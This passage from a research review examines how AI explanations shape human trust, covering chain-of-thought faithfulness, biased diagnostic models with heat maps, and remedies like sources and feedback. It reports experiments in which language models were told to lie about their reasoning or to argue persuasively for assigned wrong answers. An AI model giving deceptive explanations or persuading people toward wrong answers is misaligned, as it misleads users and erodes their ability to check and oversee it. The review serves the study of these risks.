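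This test is somewhat harsh on readers. When the same fact appears twice, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so a reader who picks the sentence about 60 metres may be right that the model uses it when it is there. Still, the result shows that people can't predict what the model will do when its reasoning changes, and they would need to do this to use a chain of thought as an explanation.

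*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also cites a study of deliberately false explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who gets headline suggestions from AI assistants. Some suggestions came with an explanation from a model that had been told to lie about its reasoning. People trusted these assistants about as much as the others when they rated each response separately, but they ranked the false explanations lower when they compared several responses side by side.

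However, people who rated responses separately gave similar scores to responses with no explanation at all. So the false explanations didn't create trust in that setting, and people just didn't rate the assistant lower for them. The ratings had no consequences, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly honest explanations may not have been faithful either.

Experience with AI may offer some protection. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI's suggestion was wrong and differed from a person's first choice. When the explanation was text, people without AI experience switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, and people with experience did so 36.9% of the time. But the experienced group switched more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart.

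### The effect of more detail

Readers can also treat an explanation as a sign of quality without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign that the AI was competent instead of judging each one separately. Conversely, 28 participants in the study by Kim and colleagues wrote that they had rejected an answer when it came without an explanation, and one wrote that the missing explanation made the answer "too hard to trust".

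The bar-exam study is the most direct evidence that a large amount of detail can raise people's trust in a model. Correll and colleagues argue that the detail soothed or numbed people until they stopped looking for problems. But the fullest display differed from the others in content as well as length. The charts and similar candidates it showed may have suggested particular reasons for the predictions, which would raise trust even in a short display. Testing an equally long display of material unrelated to the candidates would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

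Other results suggest that length alone isn't enough to increase trust. People accepted slightly fewer answers when shown a full chain of thought than when shown an argument for the answer, and they found the chain of thought less helpful, even though it is usually much longer. Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive their explanations were while keeping them similar in length. Reliance seemed to taper off for the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

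### Readers who supply the intended rule

When an explanation doesn't state the model's rule, people tend to assume the rule is sensible. Correll and colleagues call these guesses "folk algorithms". For example, people who see a candidate's grades, class rank and test scores listed may guess that the model used them. Even people who criticized the model could make this assumption. One participant, a law student, objected that grades and rankings are imperfect predictors of who will pass, which would have been a fair objection if the model had used them.

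The bail study fits this account too. Of the students who saw an explanation without race, gender, jail time or missed court dates, 70% would have trusted the model, even though the explanation lacked the two features they most wanted. The figure was 88% when the explanation included those two features, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

Readers can assume that a model learned the intended rule even when the explanation points to a different one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial, published in *JAMA*, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with respiratory failure, sometimes with the help of an AI model. Some models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the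 clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| Help from AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

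The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval, from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, is consistent with a useful benefit but not with a full recovery.

This failure differs from the one in the bail study because the heat maps did show that something was wrong. In the wolf and husky experiment, a similar warning led most of the students who had trusted the classifier to stop trusting it after they saw snow highlighted. Snow was easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas a clinician who sees bone highlighted on a chest X-ray has to realise that the model is estimating the patient's age from it and using age as a substitute for disease. It may be easier to assume that the model has found something relevant in the chest. Jabbour gives a similar reason, that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

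Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### Remedies tested on readers

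Giving people sources to check helps them reject wrong answers, if they use the sources. When Theta's wrong answers came with links to sources and no explanation, agreement with those answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised it back to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people did open one, they got the question right 37.0% of the time despite Theta's wrong answer, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people open links.

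People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. They agreed 69.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. For example, Theta's explanation of the Brazil question put the country's share of the continent's population at over two thirds, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such contradictions to users. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, so some of the difference may come from those particular questions. A model that was better at writing false explanations would also produce fewer contradictions to point out.

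Presenting arguments for and against is worth testing further, given how well it did in the study by Palod and colleagues. But when people said they had no idea how to solve a problem, it did slightly worse than showing the full chain of thought: 45.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 43.9%. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly recommends making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. General warnings seem less reliable. In the earlier study of dog-breed models with planted cues, a warning led people to reject the bad model only if they also saw scores for named concepts.

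Immediate feedback works better, at least for trust in answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for answers the researchers had assigned. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

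Even in these experiments, feedback did not fully protect people. In one of them, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The assistant had already been wrong four times, and the participant had been told so each time, but it still persuaded them in 61% of cases. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and explanations still made people follow more of the wrong predictions.

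Feedback also teaches people little about how a model reaches its answers. Participants who had used the consistently wrong assistant recognised that it was often wrong, but considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. For the bar-exam model, feedback could even make misplaced trust worse, because someone who checked its predictions for randomly chosen candidates would find about 94% of them right and might reasonably trust it more.

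To learn a model's rules, a reader needs to see them or be able to ask about them. Nearly all the law students who saw the bail model's real rules rejected it, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish how well such exploration works, and it depends on knowing what to ask. Any law student would think to ask a bail model about race, but someone using the biased pneumonia model would have had to think of asking about age.
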